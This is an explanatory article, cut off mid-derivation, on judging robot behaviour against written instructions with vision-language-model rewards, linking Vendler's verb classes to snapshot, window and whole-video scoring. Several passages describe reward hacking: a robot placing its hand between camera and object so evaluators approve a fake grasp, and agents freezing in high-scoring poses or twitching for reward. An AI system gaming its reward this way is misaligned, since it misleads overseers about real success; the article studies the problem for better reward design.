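# Which natural-language goals can be judged from snapshots and which need whole trajectories

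## Scoring behaviour against an instruction, and the four time patterns of verbs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The reward is easy to define for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss nothing, but hard to define for everyday tasks, because someone would have to express in code what a tidy table or a well-stirred pot of soup looks like. Since 2022, researchers have therefore tried to derive the reward from a written instruction. They use a *vision-language model*, a neural network that relates images to text, to measure how well pictures of the agent's behaviour match the instruction.

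Whether a robot's behaviour can be judged from a snapshot depends on the instruction. "Be kneeling" describes something a photograph can show. "Stir the soup" describes an activity that continues for a while, and "wash the plate, then dry it" describes two actions in a fixed order. Philosophers and linguists sorted verbs by such time patterns decades before anyone trained robots on sentences, and their classes help work out how much of a robot's behaviour a judge needs to see.

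### From a camera image to a reward

Suppose a one-armed household robot works in a kitchen while a fixed camera films it at ten pictures a second. Each picture is a *frame*, or snapshot, of the scene at one moment. The *trajectory* is all of the robot's behaviour from start to end. If the robot spends half a minute on a drawer, the camera records 300 frames. These are only a sample of the trajectory, and they miss whatever happened between frames or behind the robot's arm.

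Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write a trajectory as a sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, where $s_t$ is the condition of the environment at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. Each step earns a reward $r_t$, and the total for the trajectory, the *return*, is the discounted sum

$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

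The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 100 counts for about 37% of the same reward at the start. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a higher expected return, but not towards anything the return leaves out.

To fill in $r_t$, Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021. CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a language encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on pairs of pictures and captions makes the two vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions and those of a mismatched pair point in different ones. The reward for a frame $o_t$ under an instruction $l$ is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors, the *cosine similarity*:

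$$r_t = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \text{CLIP}_I(o_t)}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l) \rVert \; \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(o_t) \rVert} .$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. A real model's vectors have many hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the text "an open drawer" becomes (3, 4), a frame with the drawer open becomes (4, 3), and a frame with the drawer shut becomes (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The open drawer scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the shut one scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0. The formula uses only the current frame, so a frame gets the same score whatever came before it.

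Rocamonde and colleagues used this reward to train a simulated humanoid on eight tasks, each described by a single sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For each task, a human rater watched 100 trajectories and counted the time steps in which the humanoid was doing what the sentence described. A trajectory passed if these made up at least half of its time steps. The pass rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make balancing on one leg impossible.

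All eight tasks are postures. Even "standing up", which can mean the movement of rising from the floor, was treated as a posture to hold for at least half of the time. The researchers deliberately chose tasks with a goal condition because those are the easiest to specify with a model that takes single images, and they named video encoders as the way to go beyond such tasks.

### Every frame, the last frame, or the whole video

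The humanoid's reward was a *frame-level reward*, in which the model scores each frame separately and the return is the sum of those scores. The kitchen robot's reward is a *final-frame score*, in which the model compares only the last image with the instruction. A *whole-video score* also gives one number per trajectory, but the model computes it from the full sequence of frames.

Real systems do not always fit a single category. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a simulated home and on an emulated Android phone. Their reward model compared each frame with the instruction and with a set of other possible goals, then converted the similarities into a probability that the frame showed the instructed goal. If the probability passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended; otherwise it received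 0 and continued. The model checked every frame, but in a successful episode the entire reward came from the last one, so the method is a final-frame score with a stopping rule.

RoboCLIP, also from 2023, is the early example of whole-video scoring. According to Baumli and colleagues, it encodes the video of a trajectory as one vector and takes the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector of the task description. The formula is the same as before, with a video in place of the image. Rocamonde and colleagues note that RoboCLIP worked mainly from video demonstrations of the task and had only basic results with written descriptions.

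Researchers have since built reward models that use more than one frame but less than the full recording. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 reward models for robots. Some take a single image, some a *window* (a short run of consecutive frames), some everything up to the present moment, and some the complete recording. Liang and colleagues argue that this choice limits what a model can identify. A single frame can show whether the scene fits the goal, but judging the direction of a change takes at least two frames, one before and one after. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe a trade-off. A single image is quick to score and can be used while the robot is still moving, but scenes that look alike can mean different things depending on what led up to them. Longer stretches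 of video would resolve the ambiguity but are harder to use during the task.

Many newer models learn from recordings of robots succeeding and failing. Plain CLIP similarity is no longer the best method available, but it is still the usual point of comparison. *MARVL* (2026), which presents a reward method for robot arms, describes the similarity between the goal text and the current image as a common choice, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes it among its baselines. But *MARVL* also reports that for five instructions, including opening a door, a drawer and a window, the images matched their own instruction hardly better than they matched the other four.

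Some of that weakness probably comes from the verbs. Baumli and colleagues tried several wordings of the app-opening task on the Android phone. Agents did better with "Screenshot of [app] on Android" than with "Open [app]". The researchers guess that this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows more often than what somebody is doing. A simpler point is that "open" names a change, and a screenshot can show only the result.

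Other verbs are hard to judge even from the result. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) examines 27,271 recordings of a remote-controlled robot arm, each with a written instruction, and sorts the instructions into 17 classes by verb. The verbs carried information about both how the scene changed and how the arm moved. The information about movement was concentrated in verbs whose end results can look alike even though the arm moves differently.

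### Vendler's four classes

The standard classification of verbs by time pattern comes from the philosopher Zeno Vendler, who in 1957 divided them into states, activities, achievements and accomplishments. The idea goes back to Aristotle, and Gilbert Ryle and Anthony Kenny developed it around the same time as Vendler, according to *Lexical Aspect (Aktionsart)* (Filip, 2021).

A *state* is a condition that holds without change. Vendler's examples include knowing, believing, loving and wanting. If A loved somebody from one time to another, then A loved that person at every instant in between. The same is true of the drawer being open.

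An *activity* goes on over time and has no built-in endpoint: running, walking, swimming, pushing a cart. It goes on evenly, in the sense that "any part of the process is of the same nature as the whole". Five minutes out of ten minutes' stirring are also stirring. (Later linguists dispute how far down this goes, since lifting one leg is not running.)

An *accomplishment* is a process that leads to a built-in endpoint, such as running a mile, drawing a circle, building a house or writing a novel. Its parts differ from the whole, so if Sam took ten minutes to draw a circle, Sam did not draw it in the first five.

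An *achievement* is a change that happens at a moment, such as recognizing someone, finding something, winning a race or reaching a summit. *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect* (2022) describes an achievement as having an endpoint, with no process leading up to it in the verb's meaning. For example, hours of climbing may come before someone reaches a summit, but the verb "reach" does not describe them.

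Vendler supported his classification by looking at which expressions each kind of verb combines with. One test is the progressive, the "is doing" form. "Kim was running" and "Kim was assembling a desk" are ordinary English, while "John is knowing the answer" is not. Another is the time phrase. People run for an hour but draw a circle in an hour, and swapping the phrases sounds odd. Achievements go naturally with a clock time, as in "the detective found the body at 4 p.m."

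| Class | Vendler's examples | For the kitchen robot | Progressive | "for an hour" | "in an hour" | Built-in endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | know, love | the drawer is open | no | yes | only for the onset | no |
| Activity | run, push a cart | stir the soup | yes | yes | only for the onset | no |
| Accomplishment | run a mile, draw a circle | set the table | yes | no | yes | yes |
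| Achievement | find, reach the summit | find the salt | no | no | yes | yes |

"Only for the onset" covers sentences like "Sally knew the answer in five seconds", where the phrase measures the time until the knowing began.

The last column shows whether a description is *telic*, meaning it has a built-in endpoint, or *atelic*, meaning it has none. The terms go back to Howard Garey, also in 1957. If "the robot was stirring the soup" is true, then "the robot stirred the soup" is true as well, even if the robot was interrupted. But "the robot was setting the table" can be true of a robot that never set the table, because its battery died partway through. A recording that stops early therefore still contains a complete case of stirring, but no case of setting the table.

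Many linguists add a fifth class, *semelfactives* or, more plainly, *momentary events*, for verbs such as "blink", "flash" and "knock". *Tense, Aspect, and Event Structure*, the introduction to a collection of papers on time in language, describes these events as instantaneous and atelic. For example, a knock on a door takes almost no time and leaves the door unchanged.

The tests don't separate verbs as cleanly as the table suggests. Filip shows that nearly every state verb can appear in the progressive in some context ("I'm living in California"), and concludes that the tests pick out overlapping clusters of verbs. Posture verbs such as "sit" and "stand" take the progressive easily, and the linguist David Dowty doubted that a single film frame is enough to verify them, which is awkward for a method whose best results are postures. The class also depends more on the whole phrase than on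 the verb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) classes "drink wine" as an activity and "drink a bottle of wine" as an accomplishment.

### Preparation, culmination and consequent state

Moens and Steedman (1988), in *Temporal Ontology and Temporal Reference*, treat Vendler's four classes as different selections from one underlying structure, which they call the *nucleus* of an event. A nucleus has three phases: a preparatory process, a culmination, and a consequent state. Their running example is a climber named Harry. "Harry climbed" describes only the preparatory process. "Harry reached the top" describes the culmination, the moment when one condition of the world gives way to another. "Harry climbed to the top" covers both the process and its culmination, and "Harry is at the top" describes the state that normally follows.

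The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches the phases to Vendler's classes. Activities cover only the preparation, and states cover only the consequent phase. Achievements cover the culmination and the consequent phase, and accomplishments cover all three. Momentary events are a separate category. According to Moens and Steedman, "Harry has reached the top" sounds natural but "Harry has hiccupped" sounds strange because "has" points to a consequent state, which a hiccup normally lacks.

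Their account also explains why the robot with the dead battery can be described as having been setting the table, although it never set it. The progressive describes a process as under way, so when it combines with an accomplishment, it removes the culmination and keeps the preparation. This is why "Harry was running a mile, but he gave up after two laps" is not a contradiction.

In this theory, an event's consequent state includes only the consequences that the speaker treats as relevant. When the kitchen robot opens the drawer, the cutlery slides forward and the battery loses a little charge, but the person who said "open the drawer" had neither in mind. This matters for rewards because even a judge with a perfect recording would have to know which of the later facts the instruction is about.

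The three phases appear very differently in the robot's 300 frames. Reaching for the handle and pulling it fill a long run of frames. The culmination, when the drawer comes to count as open, may fall between two frames. The drawer then appears open in every later frame until someone shuts it. A frame-level reward uses all of these frames, one at a time, a final-frame score uses only the last, and a whole-video score uses the sequence. Which of the three has the information needed to identify a state, an activity, an achievement, an accomplishment or a momentary event?

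## States: what can be true, and visible, at a single moment

A goal is *judgeable from a snapshot* when one frame, with no knowledge of earlier or later frames, settles whether the goal is met at that moment. In symbols, let $h(\tau, t)$ be 1 if the agent meets the goal at time $t$ of trajectory $\tau$, and 0 if it does not. The goal is judgeable from a snapshot if some function $f$ of the frame $o_t$ alone gives the right answer,

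$$h(\tau, t) = f(o_t),$$

for every trajectory the agent could produce and every moment in it. One pair of situations is enough to rule this out. If two trajectories contain identical frames, and the agent meets the goal in one but not in the other, no $f$ can be right about both.

Whether a goal meets the definition depends on the evidence in the frame, not the judge's skill. Crossed arms qualify because anyone can check them in a photograph, even though the humanoid trained with CLIP never learned to cross its arms. "The drawer is open" qualifies only if the drawer is visible, so it fails when the robot's back blocks the camera's view. The judge may use general knowledge, such as what an open drawer looks like, but not knowledge of what happened earlier or later in the trajectory.

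### Why states suit single frames

In *The Effects of Aspectual Class on the Temporal Structure of Discourse*, Dowty (1986) based a test on Vendler's rule that a state holds at every instant while it lasts. A sentence describes a state if, whenever it is true over an interval, it is also true over every smaller interval inside it. Someone who slept from one o'clock until two was asleep during every part of that hour. Building a house, an accomplishment, fails the test.

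This makes states well suited to single-frame scoring. Suppose the kitchen drawer is open for the last 200 of the camera's 300 frames. Each of those frames, taken alone, is a case of the drawer being open, so a reward of 1 per open frame adds up to 200 and measures how long the goal held. Splitting the recording into frames loses only what happened between them, when someone could in principle have shut the drawer and opened it again. Building a house can't be counted this way, because no single frame is a case of building a house.

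A single frame of a state doesn't show when the state began or when it ends. *Stative by construction*, a linguistic study of state sentences, gives the example of Fred, who was at home on Tuesday. For all the speaker or the listener knows, he had been there since Monday and stayed on afterwards. Similarly, a picture of an open drawer doesn't show when the drawer opened or whether the robot was involved.

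A sentence can pass Dowty's test and still not be judgeable from a snapshot. He showed that every sentence in the progressive passes. In his simplified account, "John is walking to the station" is true at a given time if that time falls inside a longer interval over which John walks to the station. Any smaller part of that time also falls inside the longer interval, so the sentence is true then too and counts as a state. But its truth depends on the longer interval, which a snapshot doesn't show. A photograph of John in mid-stride looks the same whether he is walking to the station or to the pub next door.

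### The book on the table

Dowty's best-known example of the difficulty, which Filip retells, comes from his 1979 book. A single film frame shows a book on a table. The book may be at rest, or it may be sliding across the table and about to drop off the edge, and the frame doesn't show which. "The book is on the table" is true in both cases, but "The book is lying on the table" is true only if the book stays where it is for at least a short while.

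Dowty concluded that "sit", "stand" and "lie" form a group of their own, which he called *interval statives*. They describe no change, so they are states, but checking them takes information from two or more moments. He used this idea to explain why "the book is lying on the table" sounds natural while "New Orleans is lying at the mouth of the Mississippi" sounds odd. The progressive suits things that might have moved, and cities don't move. In Dowty's full classification, which he called "fuzzy" and which Oehl reproduces in *Predicate Classes*, "be asleep" and "be in the garden" are states that hold at a moment, while "sit", "stand" and "lie" have a separate row.

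By the definition above, "be on the table" can be judged from a snapshot but "be lying on the table" strictly cannot. This makes little difference in practice, because a book sliding at 20 centimetres a second moves two centimetres between consecutive frames of the kitchen camera, so two frames are enough to show the motion.

Evidence from German appears to point the opposite way. In *On Davidsonian and Kimian States*, Maienborn observes that a German speaker can say the equivalent of "I saw the book lie on the table" but not "I saw the book be on the table". The German verbs for sleeping and gleaming also work after "saw", while those for weighing a kilo and resembling an aunt do not. From this and other tests, Maienborn concludes that lying and sleeping are things in the world that people can perceive, whereas being on the table or being tired is an abstract object that people can think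 about but not perceive. Dowty could verify from one frame that the book is on the table, but on Maienborn's account nobody can see that state.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Maienborn asks what kind of thing a phrase refers to, while Dowty asks how much one has to know before asserting it. Evidence is what matters for a reward model, and a photograph of a dripping dress on a clothesline is good evidence that the dress is wet, even if one can't grammatically say in German that someone "saw it be wet".

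### Truth, physics and appearance

The sliding book also shows that "at a single moment" can mean different things. Physics describes a body at an instant by its velocity as well as its position, and a robot simulator stores both at every time step, so one time step is enough to tell a sliding book from a still one. Someone who has only positions, such as anyone looking at a sharp picture, needs Dowty's two moments.

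It helps to ask three things separately about a goal. Can it be true at an instant? Does the full physical state at that instant, including velocities and everything hidden from view, settle whether it is true? And does an image show it? ("Settle" has to exclude calculating the past or the future from the laws of physics, or a sufficiently complete description of one instant would settle almost anything.)

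| Goal | True at an instant? | Settled by the full physical state? | Shown by an image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be kneeling | yes, or over a very short interval if it is like "sit" | yes | mostly, but not whether the body is tipping over |
| be asleep | yes | yes, if the state includes the brain | no |
| be locked | yes | yes | rarely |
| be fragile | yes | only by working out what a knock would do | no |
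| be polite | doubtful | no | no |

Dowty gives sleep as an example of a state, but it is hard to judge from camera images because a person with closed eyes may be pretending. A locked door usually looks identical to an unlocked one because the bolt is hidden inside the frame. Ten minutes of video of the closed door would be no better than one picture. Extra frames help with the book because they show motion, but they help with the lock only if they include an event that reveals its state, such as the two seconds in which somebody turns the key or tries the handle.

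Fragility is a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way if something happens. Filip explains such words through the philosopher W. V. Quine's treatment of "soluble", in which sugar is soluble at a given time if it would dissolve in water at that time. The sugar has this disposition at every moment, even while it sits in its bowl. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile in the same way. A viewer can recognize it as a wine glass and infer that it would break, but a good plastic copy would look the same in a picture. Household instructions can also involve dispositions without naming them. If someone asks the kitchen robot for a stable stack of plates, they want one that would survive a nudge, and a photograph shows only that the stack has not fallen yet.

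"Be polite" has the same form as "be tall", but it can describe something a person does. Filip notes that "What John did was be polite" is acceptable English, while "What John did was be tall" is not. In the first sentence, "be" means something close to "act", so "be polite" describes conduct under John's control. Dowty's table lists "be polite" among the states, but marks it "possibly". Whether a waiter's silence is polite depends on whether the guest has just asked a question, and a second later even an exact physical description of the dining room would contain that question only as a trace in two people's memories.

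### What the humanoid had to do

In Rocamonde and colleagues' study, the humanoid passed every trial for five of the eight postures. All eight belong to the same family as "sit", "stand" and "lie", which, on Dowty's account, should be just beyond what a model can judge from one image at a time.

The written criteria for passing included things a still picture can't settle. To count as kneeling, the humanoid had to have both knees on the floor and not be losing its balance or kneeling in the air. "Standing up" meant standing without falling. The rater, who was one of the researchers, judged videos and so had more evidence than CLIP did. The judgements were coarse, because the rater marked each 100-step trajectory as successful for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. Rocamonde and colleagues describe the procedure as very basic and possibly biased.

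The missing information probably did so little harm because the reward was summed over frames. A humanoid that is tipping over in one frame is on its side several frames later, which looks nothing like kneeling, so the agent loses reward for the fall once the result is visible. Summing also favours holding the posture for as long as possible, which goals worded with "stay" or "keep" explicitly require.

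Rocamonde and colleagues had a second way of checking the reward, which required no training. A person labelled a large set of images, one by one, as showing the goal or not. An ideal reward would be 1 for the goal images and 0 for the rest, and the researchers measured how closely the CLIP reward followed it. If $p$ is the share of goal images, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average CLIP rewards of goal and non-goal images, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the CLIP reward over all of them, the correlation between the CLIP reward and the ideal one is

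$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

The researchers converted this correlation, $\rho$, into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a reward that ranks everything backwards. Suppose half of the images show kneeling, and their average reward is 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the others. If the standard deviation across all the images is 0.025, then $\rho = (0.5/0.025) \times 0.04 = 0.8$, and the distance is about 0.32. CLIP rewards for good and bad frames can therefore be close together and still be useful, provided they don't vary much for other reasons.

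This check makes sense only for goals that can be judged from a snapshot. Someone labelling images for "stir the soup" would have no correct label for a picture of a spoon standing in a pot.

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models on kneeling and found that the outcome depended heavily on model size. As the models grew, the distance to the human labels shrank smoothly, but the trained humanoid's success rate jumped from 0% with each of the three smaller models to 100% with the largest. When Baumli and colleagues increased model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the rewards also became more accurate, and the agents trained on them did more of what the instructions asked.

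The look of the simulation mattered almost as much. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the humanoid passed 36% of the kneeling trials. More realistic surfaces raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. A person could have judged the goal from a single frame in any of these versions. A frame-level reward can therefore fail because of a weak model or an odd-looking scene, and both are worth ruling out before concluding that the goal can't be judged from one frame.

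*MVR* (2026), which shapes rewards from video shot from several viewpoints, calls the humanoid's postures "static tasks" and uses the CLIP method as a baseline. It runs that baseline with ViT-H-14 to match the size of its own video model, but ViT-H-14 is one of the three CLIP models that scored 0% on kneeling in the original experiment. A poor baseline result would therefore be weak evidence against scoring single images.

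Video similarity also does not always beat image similarity. *RLZero* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare simulated agents with a baseline trained on image-text similarity. Agents trained on video-text similarity won 40% of the comparisons under one training algorithm and 44.8% under another, although many of the instructions named movements, such as running or doing a cartwheel. The paper's own method won 83.2%. For "lying down", a posture, the video reward won two of five comparisons under one algorithm and all five under the other, but these are too few to support a conclusion.

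CLIP similarity is also fast to compute. *Reward-Zero* (2026) reports that CLIP takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, while captioning a frame with a larger model takes about 2 seconds. An agent in training can therefore get a CLIP reward at every step, but a caption-based reward only once every 25 to 50 steps.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Before anyone used CLIP for rewards, people judged agents' behaviour themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person compared pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, and the agent trained on that reward while the person kept comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

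The researchers also tried single frames in place of clips on their simulated robots, but they would have needed many more comparisons to get equally good results. We would expect this from the example of the sliding book. Most of these robots had to move to the right, several of them as fast as possible, and a still picture shows where a robot is but not how fast it is going.

Watching clips did not prevent the evaluators from making a different kind of mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post published alongside the paper, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. The two overlapped in the picture, so the robot only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved.

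Grasping is a state by any of the tests above. It can be true at an instant, and the full physical state determines whether it is, since the fingers either press on the object or don't. But the evaluators couldn't reliably judge depth. A hand around an object and a hand in front of it can produce the same image, so the goal can't be judged from such a snapshot. A longer clip would not have helped if the hand stayed still. OpenAI's researchers addressed this by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made distances from the camera easier to estimate.

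The case also shows why the definition covers every trajectory the agent *could* produce. In ordinary footage of robots picking things up, a hand that overlaps an object in the picture is usually holding it, so a judge who relies on the overlap will nearly always be right. Training makes the overlap unreliable, because the agent tries many behaviours and repeats whatever earns reward. If holding a hand in front of the object is easier than gripping it and earns the same reward, the agent will tend to do that instead. This is not certain to happen. Baumli and colleagues looked for the same pattern, in which the model's reward keeps rising while real success falls, and did not see it within the length of their training runs.

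People can decline to judge. Christiano and colleagues let evaluators answer "can't tell", for instance when a pendulum they were supposed to watch had left the screen, and dropped those comparisons from the data. They also removed a penalty for large motor forces from their simulated tasks, because a person watching the robot can't see such forces directly. CLIP's cosine similarity has no "can't tell" option, so a frame in which the robot's hand hides the object still gets a score, which is added to the sum with all the others.

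A hidden state can be exposed by adding a sensor or by changing the instruction so that the state has visible consequences. A second camera at the side or a pressure sensor in the fingers would have revealed the false grasp. "Hold the cup" is easy to fake from one viewpoint, but "Hold the cup above the table" is harder because a cup that nobody is gripping stays on the table.

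## Activities and momentary events: behaviour that leaves no lasting result

An open drawer stays open after the robot lets go of the handle, but stirring soup or knocking on a door leaves no lasting evidence. Once the spoon stops, the soup looks much as it did before, so a later snapshot can't show whether the robot stirred it. The camera has to record such behaviour while it is happening, and how much it has to record depends on how small a part of an activity still counts as that activity.

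### How little of a waltz is still a waltz

Vendler held that any part of an activity is of the same nature as the whole. In 1972 Michael Bennett and Barbara Partee turned this idea into a formal condition, the *subinterval property*, which has the same form as Dowty's test for states. Champollion (2015), in *Stratified reference*, writes the condition for "walk" as

$$\forall e\,\big[\text{walk}(e) \rightarrow \forall t\,[\,t \le \tau(e) \rightarrow \exists e'\,(\text{walk}(e') \wedge e' \le e \wedge t = \tau(e'))\,]\big],$$

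where $\tau(e)$ is the time that event $e$ takes up and $\le$ means "is part of". In words, for every walk and every stretch of time within it, down to single moments, some smaller walk fills exactly that stretch. If stirring met this condition, every instant of it would be a case of stirring.

The philosopher Barry Taylor objected in 1977 that many activities have parts too small to count as the activity. The standard example, which Champollion credits to Taylor and to Dowty's 1979 book, is the waltz. A waltz takes at least three steps, so John and Mary can waltz for an hour without waltzing at every moment of that hour. According to Filip, linguists now agree that the condition fits states but not activities. A film frame of a person with one foot in the air may show someone walking, running or just lifting a foot.

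Taylor made an exception for activities such as falling and blushing. He argued that even a microsecond of a fall is plausibly falling, but that an observer can know this only indirectly, from the longer period around it. So the statement that something is falling can be true at practically any moment of a fall, even though an observer can't judge it from a snapshot alone.

The smallest part of an activity that still counts as that activity has no standard length. Champollion collected real sentences about people passing folk arts from generation to generation "for thousands of years" and about a computer script looping for 3,600 milliseconds. Both describe activities, but passing on an art once takes decades, while one loop may take a fraction of a second. Filip adds that this minimum length depends on context and general knowledge as well as on the verb.

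Linguists have not settled on a replacement for the subinterval property. Champollion requires an activity to hold of very short parts, with the accompanying time phrase determining how short. Fred Landman and Susan Rothstein require it to remain the same kind of activity at each stage as it grows from its onset. Manfred Krifka considers sums instead of parts, since two stretches of walking add up to more walking. The dispute is about which phrases combine with "for an hour", and someone designing a reward does not need to settle it, because none of these proposals requires an activity to be true at an instant.

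### How long the window has to be

Suppose the smallest part of an activity that a judge can recognise lasts $\ell$ seconds. The judge then needs a window of at least $\ell$ seconds to tell whether the activity is going on, and $\ell$ seconds is enough if the part may begin anywhere in the cycle. Stirring meets this condition because a full circle of the spoon counts wherever it starts. If the kitchen robot takes two seconds per circle, 21 consecutive frames at ten frames a second span one circle. A judge can score each of the 280 such windows in the 300-frame recording separately, because the frames outside a window don't affect whether the robot is stirring within it.

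Other activities have units with a fixed beginning. If three steps count as a waltz only when they start with the first step of the figure, a window that opens just after that step begins must last until the end of the next figure to contain a complete unit. A window must therefore last almost $2\ell$ seconds to guarantee that it contains one.

A window can also be minutes long. Champollion imagines a shop employee who spends fifty minutes going back and forth, pushing carts from a car park to the store fifty metres away. Each trip to the store is an accomplishment, but "John pushed carts all the way to the store for fifty minutes" describes an activity made of repeated trips. Its smallest part is a whole trip, so a two-second clip would show only a man pushing carts somewhere.

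With a shorter window than this, an agent in training might find that twitching the spoon back and forth earns the same reward as stirring, much as OpenAI's robot learned to fake a grasp. For example, two frames a tenth of a second apart show the spoon moving along the side of the pot, and most people would call that stirring, although the spoon has covered only a twentieth of a circle.

### A still pose that scores like running

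A frame-level reward scores each frame separately, but a single frame is too short to capture running, walking or stirring. Summing the rewards over the trajectory largely made up for a similar problem with kneeling, but it makes the problem worse for running.

Suppose a humanoid's stride passes through four poses, and the reward for each frame is its similarity to the text "a humanoid robot running": 0.24, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.28. Running earns an average of 0.27 per frame, while stopping and holding the second pose earns 0.30. Over 100 frames, without discounting, running earns 27 and holding the pose earns 30. Whatever the scores, holding the best-scoring pose always earns at least as much as running, because an average can't exceed its largest value, and it earns more unless all the poses score the same. A better image model could at most produce a tie, by giving the top score to every frame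 that could come from a run.

This is a derivation, and a real body may not be able to do what it describes. Both feet are off the ground during part of a running stride, and no robot can hold that pose. Holding a pose from other parts of the stride would require balancing on one foot, which Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid never learned to do. Training should find the best-scoring pose the body can hold, but that pose may earn less reward than running.

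Freezing is only one of the behaviours that such a reward fails to distinguish from running. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, point out that a model that evaluates each image independently can't teach an agent about speed, or in some cases direction. Running in slow motion passes through the same poses as running at full speed, so it gets the same average score.

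According to *MVR*, image-based methods are inherently biased towards specific static poses. The size of the effect is easiest to see when the same bodies are trained both to stand and to move. In *GenRL*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) trained several simulated bodies this way, using a fixed collection of recorded behaviour without reward labels. One reward compared the instruction with a single frame, and another compared it with the last eight frames. The results below come from agents that practised inside a learned model of their environment. A score of 0 matches an agent acting at random, and 1 matches an expert.

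| Body | Instruction | Single-frame reward | Eight-frame reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | stand | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Walker | walk | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Walker | run | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Quadruped | stand | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Quadruped | walk | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Quadruped | run | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Stickman | stand | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Stickman | walk | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Stickman | run | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The single-frame reward taught all three bodies to stand but did badly on walking and running. This fits the derivation, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The rewards differed in their vision models as well as in the number of frames, and the results also depended on the learning method. With a method that stays closer to the recorded behaviour, the walker scored 0.41 for walking under the single-frame reward and 0.40 under the eight-frame reward. The scores don't show whether the unsuccessful walkers froze,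 fell over or did something else.

More frames did not always help, and the stickman stood much better with the single-frame reward. Mazzaglia and colleagues' own method turns the instruction into a short imagined sequence for the agent to match. It has a related weakness, because the imagined sequences often show slight motion even when the instruction describes something static.

Video generation researchers have measured the loss of movement directly. *NoisEasier* (2026) averages image-text scores over the frames of a generated video, and reports that such rewards often push the generator towards static content. It adds a separate reward for motion to counteract this. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) calls the effect "motion collapse". When a video editor was fine-tuned against a reward with little sensitivity to motion, motion fell by 61% on clips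 that contained it, while the measured match with the text improved. A reward model that also received information about changes between frames kept motion near its original level. The effect is probably stronger in video generators than in robots, because a generator can hold any pose without having to keep its balance.

Rewarding a robot for motion alone would not reliably fix the problem, because a robot dog that trembles on the spot moves a lot without walking anywhere.

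### The dog that struck a pose

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated dog on the instruction "a dog walking". The reward was the cosine similarity between the text and a video, which the video model ViCLIP encoded eight frames at a time. The dog learned to strike a particular pose and hold it indefinitely. A simulated humanoid with the same kind of reward learned to take steps, but sideways and with a lopsided posture.

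Eight frames can show whether a dog is walking or motionless, but that difference had too little effect on the reward. This may be because a picture of a dog already matches much of the phrase "a dog walking". Luo and colleagues mention this risk for their own method. Its reward may depend mainly on the noun, so some instructions could leave the agent stationary.

Luo and colleagues' method uses a *diffusion model*, a generator trained to remove noise from images. The method adds noise to a frame and has the model predict that noise twice, once with the instruction and once without. The more the instruction changes the prediction, the higher the reward. A second term raises the reward when the instruction makes the prediction more accurate. For postures, they scored single frames. For walking, they used a video generator and a sliding window, and averaged the reward at each step over all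 the windows that contained the new frame, so that the frame was scored as the beginning, middle and end of a movement.

They tried windows of one, two, four and eight frames and used four for the dog. With eight or more, the agents did consistently worse. They learned a coherent motion and repeated it, but their poses matched the text less well. The window must be long enough to show the activity, but the model that judges it can limit how long the window can be.

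With the four-frame window, the dog took steps. It scored about 60 on the simulator's measure of walking, compared with 15 for the dog that froze and 280 for a dog trained directly on that measure. Some of the gap between 60 and 280 is unsurprising, because the simulator measures speed with a sensor and may require a particular pace, which the words "a dog walking" don't specify.

### The wiper that seems to stand still

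A window can be long enough and still contain too few frames. Imagine a windscreen wiper that sweeps across and back once per second, and a camera that takes one picture per second. If the wiper swings a distance $A$ to either side of the middle, its position after $t$ seconds is

$$x(t) = A \sin(2\pi t + \varphi),$$

where $\varphi$ fixes its position at the start of filming. The camera takes its pictures at $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, and adding a whole number of cycles doesn't change a sine, so for every picture $k$

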